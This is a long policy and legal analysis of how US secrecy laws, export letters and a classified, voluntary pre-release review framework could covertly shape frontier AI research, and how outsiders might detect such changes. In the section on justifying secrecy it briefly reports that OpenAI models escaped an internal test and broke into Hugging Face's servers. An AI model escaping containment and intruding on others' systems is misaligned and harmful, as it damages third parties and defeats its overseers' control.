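The Act's emergency clause could also be interpreted in secret. An order in force during a declared national emergency stays in force until six months after the emergency ends, without yearly renewal. President Truman's 1950 emergency kept orders in force this way until 1979. A classified opinion could conclude that the 2015 cyber emergency has the same effect today. The National Emergencies Act is an argument against this conclusion, since it requires presidents to name the provisions they rely on. But an inventor who never saw the opinion would have no reason to make that argument.

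Courts have hardly examined the law. Nestor argues that a secrecy order may be an unconstitutional prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it occurs. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, a married couple who invented a defense against heat-seeking missiles, made this argument in a lawsuit against the Air Force. By then the government had lifted the order, so the judge held that they no longer had standing to make the argument. They eventually received $63,000. An inventor who sues while an order is in force may face the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of court.

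### Secret from the moment of creation

The Atomic Energy Act dates from 1946, and Congress rewrote it in 1954. It creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers "all data concerning" three subjects:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of that material to produce energy

The definition excludes anything the government has declassified, but it doesn't depend on who produced the data. A student working at home who figures out an unpublished detail of a nuclear weapon's design creates Restricted Data, even if no official has seen it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Disclosing it is a crime if the person intends to injure the United States or help a foreign country, or has reason to believe the disclosure will do so.

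*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) reports that only one court has squarely considered this doctrine. In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government argued that the design was still Restricted Data and asked a federal judge to stop the magazine from publishing it.

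Judge Robert Warren blocked publication in March. Eight years earlier the Supreme Court had let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, but Warren thought a bomb design was far more dangerous than a history. The government could also rely on a specific statute, which it had lacked in the earlier case. The ban lasted about six months. In September a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. The magazine published the article in November.

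No higher court ruled on whether Warren was right, so the law still stands. The only ruling in its favor, however, is a preliminary order from one judge. The case also exposed a practical weakness of born secrecy, since the government could silence one author but not everyone else who could work out the same thing.

### The cryptographers and the NSA

In the 1970s, university researchers began publishing serious work on cryptography, a field in which the NSA had worked largely alone. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, warned the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, that papers at its conferences might violate arms export rules. The NSA said he had written as a private citizen. That October Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor, followed the advice of the university's lawyer and presented his students' papers himself so that the students would not bear the legal risk.

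In May 1978, OLC advised President Carter's science adviser that the export rules were unconstitutional where they made private scientists get approval before sharing ideas about cryptography. A House committee printed the opinion in 1980, but the State Department left the wording of the rules in place for several more years. Someone who read only the published rules would not have known that the government's lawyers considered them partly invalid. When a legal opinion is obscure, the public can therefore miss a limit on the government's power as well as an expansion of it.

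Meanwhile, the NSA was using the Invention Secrecy Act. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied to patent an encryption device, and in April 1978 he received a secrecy order. The university's chancellor, Werner Baum, protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order in June. The inventors of the Phasorphone, which disguised voices on telephone calls, also received one that year. They went to the press, and the government lifted the order a few months later.

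Publicity worked much faster here than lawsuits usually do. It was possible because the Act forbids disclosing an invention but doesn't expressly forbid saying that an order exists. An AI laboratory could probably also announce that it had received an order, as long as it didn't disclose the technique the order covered.

The NSA then sought cooperation instead. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the agency before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, and authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. The arrangement suited the NSA because a court would have little basis for striking down a request that authors could refuse. It was also better for researchers than a threat of prison, and the terms were public.

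### Could either law reach AI research?

AI laboratories keep many of their most valuable training methods as trade secrets, which the Invention Secrecy Act does not cover unless someone files for a patent. Nestor adds that a 2013 change in patent law gave inventors more freedom to disclose an invention before filing, which makes secrecy orders less effective. A researcher who wants to make a method public can post it online before applying for a patent.

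If a laboratory did apply for a patent on a training method, a secrecy order could disrupt its work. These orders typically forbid telling anyone who didn't already know about the invention, including the company's own employees, so the laboratory would need permission to teach the method to new engineers. But the Act forbids disclosing an invention, not using it, so to block a model trained with the method, officials would have to argue that releasing the model discloses the method. That argument seems weak, since customers who question a chatbot learn very little about how its developer trained it.

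The Act would rarely affect model weights, because a patent applicant can describe a method without disclosing the weights it produces. It would also rarely affect safety findings, since nobody is likely to patent a new jailbreak. But a company might patent a defense against one, and the Act could then suppress the defense while the jailbreak circulated freely.

The Atomic Energy Act could cover some safety findings without any new interpretation. Suppose a government physicist asks a model for help with a warhead, and the model gives a correct design detail that the government has never released. The answer is Restricted Data, and a report identifying it as correct probably would be too.

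Officials would need a bolder reading to cover the weights. They could argue that weights able to produce the design contain "data concerning" atomic weapons, so the laboratory may not publish them. This reading might cover many large models, since nearly all of them have learned some nuclear physics, although the exclusion for declassified information would exempt textbook material. A court might well find the reading too broad. Still, it fits the statute's wording better than many of the readings officials would need elsewhere, and the secrecy of the underlying nuclear facts would give them a ready reason to classify their legal opinion.

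General training methods and a model's hacking skills have no nuclear link. The executive order on ordinary classification covers information about them only if the government owns, produces or controls it. That includes a federal tester's report on a model, but not a laboratory's own experiment, unless officials stretch the meaning of "control".

### Proposals to classify AI research

Alex Mark of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think Congress could extend the nuclear model to AI. They argue that dangerous research findings may need secrecy as much as dangerous models need testing before release. They conclude that no existing statute lets an agency classify privately funded AI research. They think the major-questions doctrine would require Congress to grant that power explicitly.

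Even under a new statute, the First Amendment would limit the government's power to stop a researcher from publishing. The government would have to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, a test from the Pentagon Papers case. Mark and Scher note that in the nuclear case officials had direct evidence of what the bomb could do. They wrote in September 2025 that there had been no comparable demonstration for AI.

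The Constitution probably protects some parts of a model more than others. Training algorithms probably count as speech because people write them and discuss them with one another, while weights probably do not because they are instructions to a machine. This distinction comes partly from a 1999 appeals court ruling on encryption software, and that ruling does not bind other courts. If courts accept the distinction, the government would find it easier to stop a laboratory from releasing weights than to stop a professor from publishing an algorithm, even though the algorithm might help more rivals.

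Mark and Scher acknowledge that secrecy would be harder to enforce for AI than for nuclear bombs. A foreign government that learns how a bomb works still needs uranium or plutonium, whereas ideas about AI spread online and computing equipment is much easier to get than either material. Their legal analysis counts against premise 3 for most AI research, but it is mainly a prediction of what a judge would decide, and a judge might not see a classified legal opinion for years.

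### The December 2026 cryptographic weaknesses

AI companies sometimes keep dangerous research secret without visible compulsion. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it "on what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, the exact dates of discovery, and the names of the algorithms.

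The statement mentions no legal order. The two secrecy laws would be a poor fit because the weaknesses are mathematical facts, which would be hard to patent, and have no evident nuclear link. The companies also had good reason to hold back without an order, since publishing an attack before defenders can prepare would put their own customers at risk. But the statement doesn't rule out another kind of order, such as an export letter about the unreleased models.

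The government had spoken first, on December 2, when three federal bodies announced that "American SI [superintelligence] companies have disclosed discoveries," as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). They saw no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate NSA notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the conflicting warnings unsettled markets, and the administration and the companies coordinated their statements of December 5.

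On this evidence, the episode isn't covert redirection, because the companies announced that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, and nothing in the statement suggests that officials required the change. Still, the consultation gave the government influence over what two private companies published about their own research, and neither secrecy law would easily have provided that influence. After the June order, both companies also knew that the government could restrict a model at a few hours' notice, which may have made them more willing to consult.

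Because the details are withheld, bitcoin owners can't tell from the statement how worried to be. According to The Rupture Brief, it doesn't specify whether the weaknesses affect the elliptic-curve mathematics behind bitcoin signatures. Naming the algorithm might help attackers find the flaw, which is a good reason for silence while companies and agencies move to safer systems. But silence may not offer protection for long, because the companies warn that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

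Davida had reason to protest in 1978 because the NSA wanted to stop him from publishing. In December 2026 the two companies publicly agreed with the government about what to withhold, so neither had an obvious reason to complain.

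## Voluntary model review under unpublished rules

Since June 2026, the US government has had a standing, voluntary procedure for examining AI models before release, which President Trump created in Executive Order 14409. The order is public, but the capability threshold that determines which models it covers is classified, and the White House has withheld the seven-page document that explains how the review works.

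### What the order says

Trump signed the executive order on June 2, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, O'Brien reported for the Associated Press. An earlier plan would have given the government 90 days with each model, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*. The final order cut this to 30 days.

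The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA director, after consulting other officials, sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a laboratory may have to ask whether its next model meets the threshold.

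Agencies had to design a voluntary framework for the review by the same deadline, August 1. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model is covered and give the government access to the model for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", outside organizations that get the model early, partly so they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

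The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though news reports usually describe them as a period before public release. The order also doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model before everyone else. If a laboratory finishes a model on March 1, the government takes its full 30 days, and the partners then have the model to themselves for six weeks, the public gets it around May 12.

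The order also states that nothing in the section on model review authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer prevents officials from citing the section as a source of licensing power, but it doesn't stop them from finding that power in another law, and a later clause preserves every authority that departments already have. The Commerce Department used one of those authorities against Anthropic that same month. If OLC still believes that a president can depart from an executive order without changing its text, Trump could also waive the disclaimer without telling anyone.

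### A finished framework that few people have read

On August 3 an unnamed White House official announced that the framework had been ready by the deadline, but would not say what it contained or who had seen it. The official implied that it was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The administration's defenders say the document is secret for national security reasons and because it is still evolving, as Mitchell reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

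Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the framework. On August 4 officials went over the framework with staff from those three companies, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller firms. The White House planned to give the details only to companies taking part in the process, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Even some people in the industry felt the meeting gave them little guidance.

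Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from press reports collected in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026). The framework reportedly covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, without clearly defining either part of that test. During review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the company's employees face restrictions on using it. If these reports are right, the review could disrupt development even when officials find nothing wrong, because developers normally keep testing and fixing a model until launch.

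Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are exempt for now, but officials told companies that they might include them later.

The framework was still secret on October 6, when Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that Democrats were demanding answers. On October 30 the government formally refused to release any of the framework.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

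OpenAI went through an informal version of this review before the framework existed. In late June it limited its new models to partners the government had vetted, at officials' request, though no public order required this. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on July 9 after working closely with the government, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

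News of the limit came on June 26, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was still off the market under the export order, so OpenAI had a recent example of what the government could do to a developer that didn't cooperate. OpenAI may have agreed out of fear, but a company could also sensibly want hospitals and banks to fix their software before a model that can attack it goes on general sale.

The public knew about the limited launch and the government's part in it, so the delay wasn't covert redirection. But people outside the process did not learn who the partners were or how officials had chosen them. If officials also asked for changes to the model during those two weeks, the public would not have learned about that request from the news of a limited launch.

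### Is this licensing in all but name?

Some critics think developers now need the government's permission to release a model. In an ordinary licensing system, such as the one for new medicines, a company may not sell a product without approval and faces a penalty if it does. Officials can refuse approval, and the company can appeal.

No known rule requires a developer to submit a model. The order only describes what developers "would be able to" do. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that the order stops short of formal licensing, and raises the concern that major developers might decline to participate, leaving gaps in the review. The review standard is secret. Theresa Payton, a White House technology chief under George W. Bush, told Mitchell that nobody has a good understanding of what would put a model "in the penalty box".

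The order contains no penalty either. The threat comes mainly from the Commerce Department's power to send another export letter. Mondaq's commentary suggests that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and harm to its reputation. This is plausible but untested, since no leading developer is publicly known to have refused a review.

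The order also does not let anyone block a release, and the developer can go ahead when the 30 days end. However, officials do approve the trusted partners. This approval is the closest thing to a permit in the arrangement, although it applies to customers rather than models. Between June 25 and September 17, the government sent AI laboratories messages naming partners it had cleared for early access to a covered model. If a laboratory proposes a bank and officials leave it off the list, the bank presumably has to wait.

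There is no known way to appeal. The order states that it creates no enforceable rights against the government, and a judge would probably be reluctant to review a request that the company was free to refuse. The bank would have an even harder time, because it might never learn that anyone had considered it.

A cautious company might treat the framework as licensing, even though legally it isn't. It would take silence at the end of the 30 days as permission and any sign of unease from the government as a refusal. Applicants for a real license can usually get a written decision and challenge it, but this company could not. A bolder company could release its model and make the government find a legal basis for stopping it. The framework's power over developers therefore depends heavily on how strong they think the government's other powers are, including the untested export theory from June.

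### How much of the secrecy is justified?

The administration has a good case for classifying the benchmark. If the NSA published its tests, foreign governments could learn what it knows about hacking, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who criticized the framework's secrecy, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the tests. Companies that hand over valuable unreleased models also need to know that officials won't leak them.

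Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major models before release, and the Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements did not provide for public transparency either.

Speed is another serious argument. Agencies wrote the framework in 60 days, far faster than Congress usually passes a law, while developers release new models every few weeks or months. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After an incident like that, it is hard to tell officials to wait for legislation. But a review in the last month before release might have come too late to prevent this incident, because the models were still in internal testing.

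None of this explains why the procedure itself has to be secret. "There is no good reason to hide how the program works," Chilson told Mitchell. The agencies could publish the steps, the deadlines and the criteria for choosing partners while keeping the tests classified. Agencies revise published rules all the time, so they have little reason to withhold this document just because it is still changing. When university cryptographers agreed to show their papers to the NSA in the 1980s, the terms were public.

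Critics also object that no statute authorizes the review. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) calls the government's recent actions on AI a "secret de facto regulatory regime" and points out that officials have not named a statutory basis for the framework. This objection depends on the claim that the review is compulsory, because the government doesn't normally need a statute to ask a company to cooperate.

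The worry about favoritism is harder to answer. Early access to a model that finds software flaws is commercially valuable because a security firm on the list could sell protection against those flaws weeks before a rival saw the model. The companies that commented on the draft also had a chance to shape rules that smaller competitors couldn't read. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. These developers have less reason to object while their models remain exempt, but if officials end the exemption, they will join a process that their biggest competitors helped design.

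Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Trump takes a close interest in how much companies donate to his political causes. The group doesn't show that a donation has affected any review. While the criteria and the list of partners stay secret, outsiders can't rule out such influence, and the administration can't easily rebut the suspicion.

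People who disagree about how strictly to regulate AI share this complaint. In early September more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right signed a letter urging the White House to publish the framework (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026).

### The lawsuit over the framework

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sent its information requests to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and BIS. It asked for the text of the framework, the names of the companies involved, and any record of "the statutory or other legal authority" behind the framework. It made the same requests about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order had also called for. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold.

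Protect Democracy sued in Washington on September 1 and asked a judge to order a full answer by the end of the month, arguing that the records would lose their value as each new model went through the process. It cited a 2006 case in which a judge ordered quick processing of a request for the legal justifications for Bush's warrantless wiretapping. But an agency ordered to respond quickly may still refuse to release the records, and the main opinions in that case stayed secret for about five more years.

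Protect Democracy had much the same experience. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the science office produced 132 pages in mid-September, nearly all of them blacked out. The two sides reached an agreement that month, and the group narrowed its request. But on October 30 the government declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

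Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the index that came with the government's letter. The index lists 30 records totaling 60 pages, and the government withheld all of them in full.

| Withheld record | Date in 2026 | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | National security; a cybersecurity statute; privileged advice or deliberation |
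| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authorities between the cyber director's office and OLC | May 24 | 7 | Privileged advice or deliberation |
| 28 messages to AI laboratories naming trusted partners | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security; a cybersecurity statute; confidential business information |

Some of these claims look stronger than others. The messages draw on confidential customer lists given to the government, and companies have a fair interest in keeping those lists from competitors. A draft order that predates the signed one by nine days also plausibly counts as internal deliberation.

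The grounds for withholding the framework are more doubtful. A White House official implied in August that the framework was unclassified, in which case the national security exemption would not apply. Someone may have classified it later, or the official may have been imprecise. The cybersecurity statute, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, mainly protects information that companies share about cyber threats, and it is hard to see how the Act covers a procedure the government wrote.

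The claim of deliberation is also harder to defend for a finished document. Protect Democracy could argue that agencies have adopted the framework as working law. The Defense Department lost the ordinary privileges in the boat-strike case because of a similar finding. But this argument wouldn't defeat the national security claim, so the court might never need to rule on it. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on any of these grounds by November 6.

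### A secret policy, and perhaps a secret interpretation

The framework looks like an unpublished policy. It sets out how officials should run a review that companies have agreed to, and it doesn't appear to change what any statute means. The NSA's threshold is closer to law because it is a general standard that other agencies presumably have to follow. The threshold might count as secret law for officials under Goitein's test, but it doesn't place a legal duty on laboratories.

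This makes the framework poor evidence for premise 3, that officials can interpret existing powers to cover frontier AI. A government confident that it can restrict a model has less need to ask for cooperation. The framework is better evidence for premise 4, that companies would comply and stay silent. Several of the largest developers have discussed its terms with officials, and none is known to have published them.

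The draft order of May 24 is the only withheld record that might contain a secret legal interpretation. The government identified it as the record covering the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The discussion with OLC may cover only the president's power to invite companies to cooperate, which hardly anyone would dispute. It may also cover what the government can do to a company that declines. If the conclusion was that giving customers access to a model is an export, for example, and the Commerce Department relied on it in June, that conclusion would be a secret legal interpretation in the full sense.

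The index isn't enough to settle this, and it may be incomplete on this point. Protect Democracy did not send a request to the Justice Department, so if OLC wrote a separate opinion and kept it in its own files, these four agencies would have had no reason to list it.

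## How outsiders could detect a covert change

In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, looked for new foreign papers on uranium and found that they had stopped appearing. Two years earlier he had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split with no outside trigger, so he knew how much Western physicists had been publishing. The biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* recounts that he concluded foreign governments had made the work secret because they were trying to build an atomic bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet program. He was right that a secret project existed, according to a 1995 book review in The New York Review of Books. But his letter may not have made any difference, because Stalin may never have seen it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*.

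Moscow already had better evidence than the gap in the journals from which Flyorov had guessed correctly. In October 1941 a spy had passed on the British government's secret Maud report, which concluded that a bomb was feasible. The historian David Holloway explains in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* that nobody acted on the report at first, because the German army was driving toward Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the spies' information was too good to be true.

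Flyorov could not have learned everything from that gap. American physicists had begun withholding papers by mutual agreement in 1940, so the silence began as their own choice, not a government order. He also could not tell which laws, if any, the American government was relying on.

An outsider could try to detect a change at an AI laboratory, the state's role in causing it, and the legal interpretation behind it, each harder to detect than the last. To show that the state caused the change, the outsider has to notice it and then rule out commercial reasons. To identify the legal interpretation, the outsider must also learn which power officials used and what they thought its words meant, which usually takes a document or a person who has read one.

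Ladar Levison closed Lavabit, his encrypted email service, which Edward Snowden had used, on August 8, 2013. Customers noticed at once, and Levison wrote the same day that the law prevented him from explaining why. The reason became public in October, when a court unsealed papers showing that the government had demanded the encryption keys protecting every customer's traffic, partly under a law about recording the addressing details of messages. An appeals court later upheld a contempt ruling against Lavabit without deciding whether that law allowed the demand, because Levison had not properly raised the issue. The public learned this much largely because he was willing to shut down his own business.

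### Securities filings

Companies that sell shares to the American public must tell investors about important risks and can face fraud claims for misleading them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it needed to go public, appeared on October 26. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks, including the company's dispute with the Pentagon and possible nationalization, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). The company also warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

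A reader can't tell from such a warning whether a secret order exists. Lawyers write broad warnings to protect the company from lawsuits, and Anthropic's two public fights with the government were reason enough to include this one.

Changes between drafts could be more informative. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a confidential draft on June 1, before the Commerce Department's export letter of June 12. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that the securities regulator requires a company to publish all its confidential drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Investors can then compare what the company wrote about government action before and after the letter. Because the letter is publicly known, the comparison would give outsiders some idea of how a company's wording changes after an order. But the regulator's staff also ask for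 revisions during their review, so a new paragraph may only reflect a request for more detail.

A laboratory's suppliers, investors and customers also disclose information about it. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, counted 999 filings by all companies that named Anthropic between January 1 and July 17, 2026. If a cloud provider lost a large block of rental income because of a defense order, the loss might appear in the provider's accounts even if the laboratory disclosed nothing.

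A company that has received a secret letter risks a lawsuit if it tells investors only that it "may" face export controls one day. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company for describing a data security problem as something that might happen after the company had already found one. The risk is smaller if the letter concerns an unannounced model, because a company only has to disclose what would matter to a reasonable investor.

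National security exemptions weaken this signal further. The regulator's rules keep classified information out of filings, although they call for a statement from an agency that the missing material is classified. A 1977 amendment to securities law also lets an agency head acting with presidential authority issue a written directive that excuses a company from keeping accurate books on a national security matter. President George W. Bush delegated this authority to the director of national intelligence in 2006. Each directive lasts a year unless renewed, and the agency must summarize its directives for the intelligence committees every October. The exemption doesn't permit a company to defraud investors, but it could let a company hide payments for a secret project.

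### Transparency reports and warrant canaries

Many technology companies publish counts of the government demands they receive. They must report national security demands only in broad bands, such as 0 to 499, so a company that received none and a company that received 400 can publish the same figure. Twitter sued for the right to publish exact numbers and lost in a federal appeals court in 2023. The count can also rise because the company has gained customers. More importantly, these bands cover demands for data, so a laboratory would have no reason to include an export letter or a rated order in them.

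A warrant canary is a published statement that a company has not received a certain kind of secret order. If one arrives, the company stops publishing the statement so that readers can infer what happened. This relies on the theory that a gag order can stop a company from disclosing the secret order, but a court would hesitate to make the company publish a lie. No American court has publicly settled whether this theory is correct.

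Canaries have sometimes worked. The discussion site Reddit included one in a report it published in January 2015 and left it out the following year. When asked about the omission, the chief executive wrote that he had been advised not to say anything either way.

Riseup, a collective in Seattle that provides email to activists, let its canary lapse in late 2016, and some users feared a sweeping surveillance order. The following February, Riseup explained that it had received two sealed FBI warrants, one about an extortion ring and the other about ransomware, so those users had guessed the wrong kind of order. Other companies forget to update a canary or reword it on a lawyer's advice. A project called Canary Watch, which tracked dozens of canaries, ended after about a year, partly because it couldn't interpret such changes reliably.

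A canary also covers only the kinds of orders its author anticipated. The statement "We have never received a national security letter" would still be true after a laboratory received an is-informed letter about exports. A laboratory could write a canary for is-informed letters, but only before receiving one.

### Court dockets and budgets

Secret lawsuits can leave traces in a court's public docket, such as a missing case number or a plaintiff called "John Doe". In 2003 a clerk's mistake exposed the case of Mohamed Kamel Bellahouel, an Algerian waiter in Florida whom officials had detained after September 11. Until then the courts had kept the case off the public docket. But judges also seal cases to protect children, informants and trade secrets, so a missing number alone is weak evidence of a covert change. A laboratory that obeys an order without suing creates no docket entry.

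Budgets are easy to misread. In 1985 a Pentagon budget document listed a project called Aurora, and aviation enthusiasts spent years looking for a secret spy plane by that name. Ben Rich, who had run Lockheed's secret aircraft division, later wrote that Aurora was a code name for funding the competition to build the B-2 bomber. A large classified AI project might leave a similar line in a budget, but an order to hold back a model would not.

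### People who know

Members of Congress who read classified papers sometimes warn the public about things they can't describe. When Senator Wyden did this in 2011, he named the Patriot Act, so attentive listeners knew that a secret interpretation of that law existed, though not what it was, two years before they learned what the phone companies were doing. A legislator who has lost a private argument also has a motive to make the winning side sound alarming, and listeners can't check whether the alarm is justified.

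Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, can read classified files and sometimes publish unclassified summaries. Their joint report on Bush's surveillance program appeared in July 2009, almost eight years after the program began. Some department heads, including the defense secretary, can stop an inspector general's inquiry on national security grounds but must then tell Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them, and their successors know that he might dismiss them too.

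Whistleblowers' legal protection depends on where they work and whom they tell. Most federal employees may tell a reporter about illegal conduct unless the information is classified or a statute specifically forbids its release. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that an agency's own regulation is not enough to forbid release. A Commerce Department official who gave a reporter an unclassified export letter they thought was illegal might therefore have a defense, but the government could cite the confidentiality clause in the export statute. Intelligence employees can safely take classified complaints only to inspectors general, certain superiors and the intelligence committees. Courts have not accepted the public interest as a defense for leakers charged under the Espionage Act.

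These rules mostly don't cover employees of an AI laboratory unless they work on government contracts. Employees can report securities fraud to the regulator, and a 2025 California law protects certain safety staff at frontier developers who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of that law to the authorities. Neither protection fits the hypothetical case very well, because an engineer there would want to reveal that the government, possibly with good reason, had made a model less capable.

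Leaked documents can reveal the change, its cause and the legal interpretation together, as the phone records order nearly did in 2013. But outsiders have to decide whether a leak is genuine, because officials or rivals sometimes plant false ones. Beria reasonably worried that the Maud report was a plant, but it was genuine.

### Watching data centers from above

Large data centers are hard to hide. The research group Epoch AI covers 96 of them, with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. It finds sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it then estimates their computing power in roughly these steps:

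1. Identify the cooling equipment in satellite images and count the units, and often their fans.
2. Estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
3. Convert total cooling into the power that the computing equipment can draw.
4. Infer the number of chips from that power and from the kinds of chips the owner was buying at the time.

The group checks the result against permits and company statements where it can. For a Google site in Omaha, its estimate of 210.5 megawatts of cooling almost exactly matched a permit. It has also made large mistakes, such as first estimating a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

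Epoch AI calculates that about 80 percent of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it puts at 200 megawatts probably has a true figure between about 143 and 280 megawatts. Its database covers an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Some standard Amazon buildings have no visible cooling fans but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

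In the earlier example, the Pentagon takes 40,000 of the 100,000 chips that a laboratory is renting. The chips stay in the same racks, so satellite images look the same. If officials left those chips idle, the site would run at about 60 percent of its capacity. Epoch AI puts average power use at 60 to 80 percent of capacity, because chips sit idle or need maintenance. Even someone metering the site's power could therefore mistake the effect of the order for normal variation.

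Epoch AI acknowledges that it often can't tell who is using a site, because rental agreements between laboratories and cloud companies are frequently secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that SemiAnalysis, which also tracks data centers from space, sells its model privately.

Satellites are better at finding new government facilities or stalled construction. In January 2025, work on the second phase of Microsoft's Wisconsin site paused, and anyone with recent images could see it. The images did not show why, and companies pause construction for many commercial reasons.

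### Hiring, publishing and delays

After the Second World War, American and British intelligence tracked the Soviet bomb effort partly by finding out which German scientists Moscow had recruited, and who had recruited them. The CIA's *On Soviet Nuclear Scent* explains that this was difficult because the Soviets were hiring hundreds of Germans and Austrians for all sorts of programs. But by the end of the year, analysts could tell that well over a hundred technicians were intended for atomic work.

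Outsiders could count a laboratory's job advertisements that require a security clearance. A sudden increase suggests more classified work, but several laboratories already have public defense contracts, which would also explain it.

Publication rates were more informative in Flyorov's day than they are now. Physicists in 1940 normally published quickly, so their silence was surprising, whereas AI companies routinely keep valuable methods to themselves. OpenAI withheld the size and training details of GPT-4 in March 2023, citing competition as well as safety. Even in Flyorov's case, some of the silence may have had another cause. Soviet observers reportedly found it suspicious that Americans did not respond to his own 1940 paper, but JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, suggests that Stalin's pact with Hitler was enough to explain the lack of response.

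A delayed launch is also a weak signal, because developers often miss their dates. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI twice postponed a freely downloadable model, the second time to run more safety tests, and released it in August. The laboratory in the invented case also says it needs more safety tests, so its announcement would look normal.

Outsiders can also ask a model the same questions every week and watch for changes. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou did something similar in 2023, and first reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers had fallen from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then pointed out that every number in the test was prime. GPT-4 had mostly switched from guessing "prime" to guessing "not prime", and its ability had hardly changed. The test had detected a real change in behavior, but the researchers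 had misread it as a loss of ability. Working out why a developer changed a model is much harder. A new refusal to discuss software flaws could come from a secret order, a new safety filter or an accident in training. Outsiders also cannot run this test on a model before its release.

| Lever | What outsiders might notice | Innocent explanation | Would they learn the legal reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
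| Export letter about a model on sale | Customers lose access | Technical failure, or caution by the company | Partly, if someone publishes the letter |
| Export letter about an unreleased model | A late launch | More testing | Probably not |
| Instruction under an emergency statute | A published emergency, and lost foreign customers | Ordinary sanctions compliance | Only which statute officials invoked |
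| Defense order for chips | A longer training run, or a smaller model | Late deliveries or a power shortage | No |
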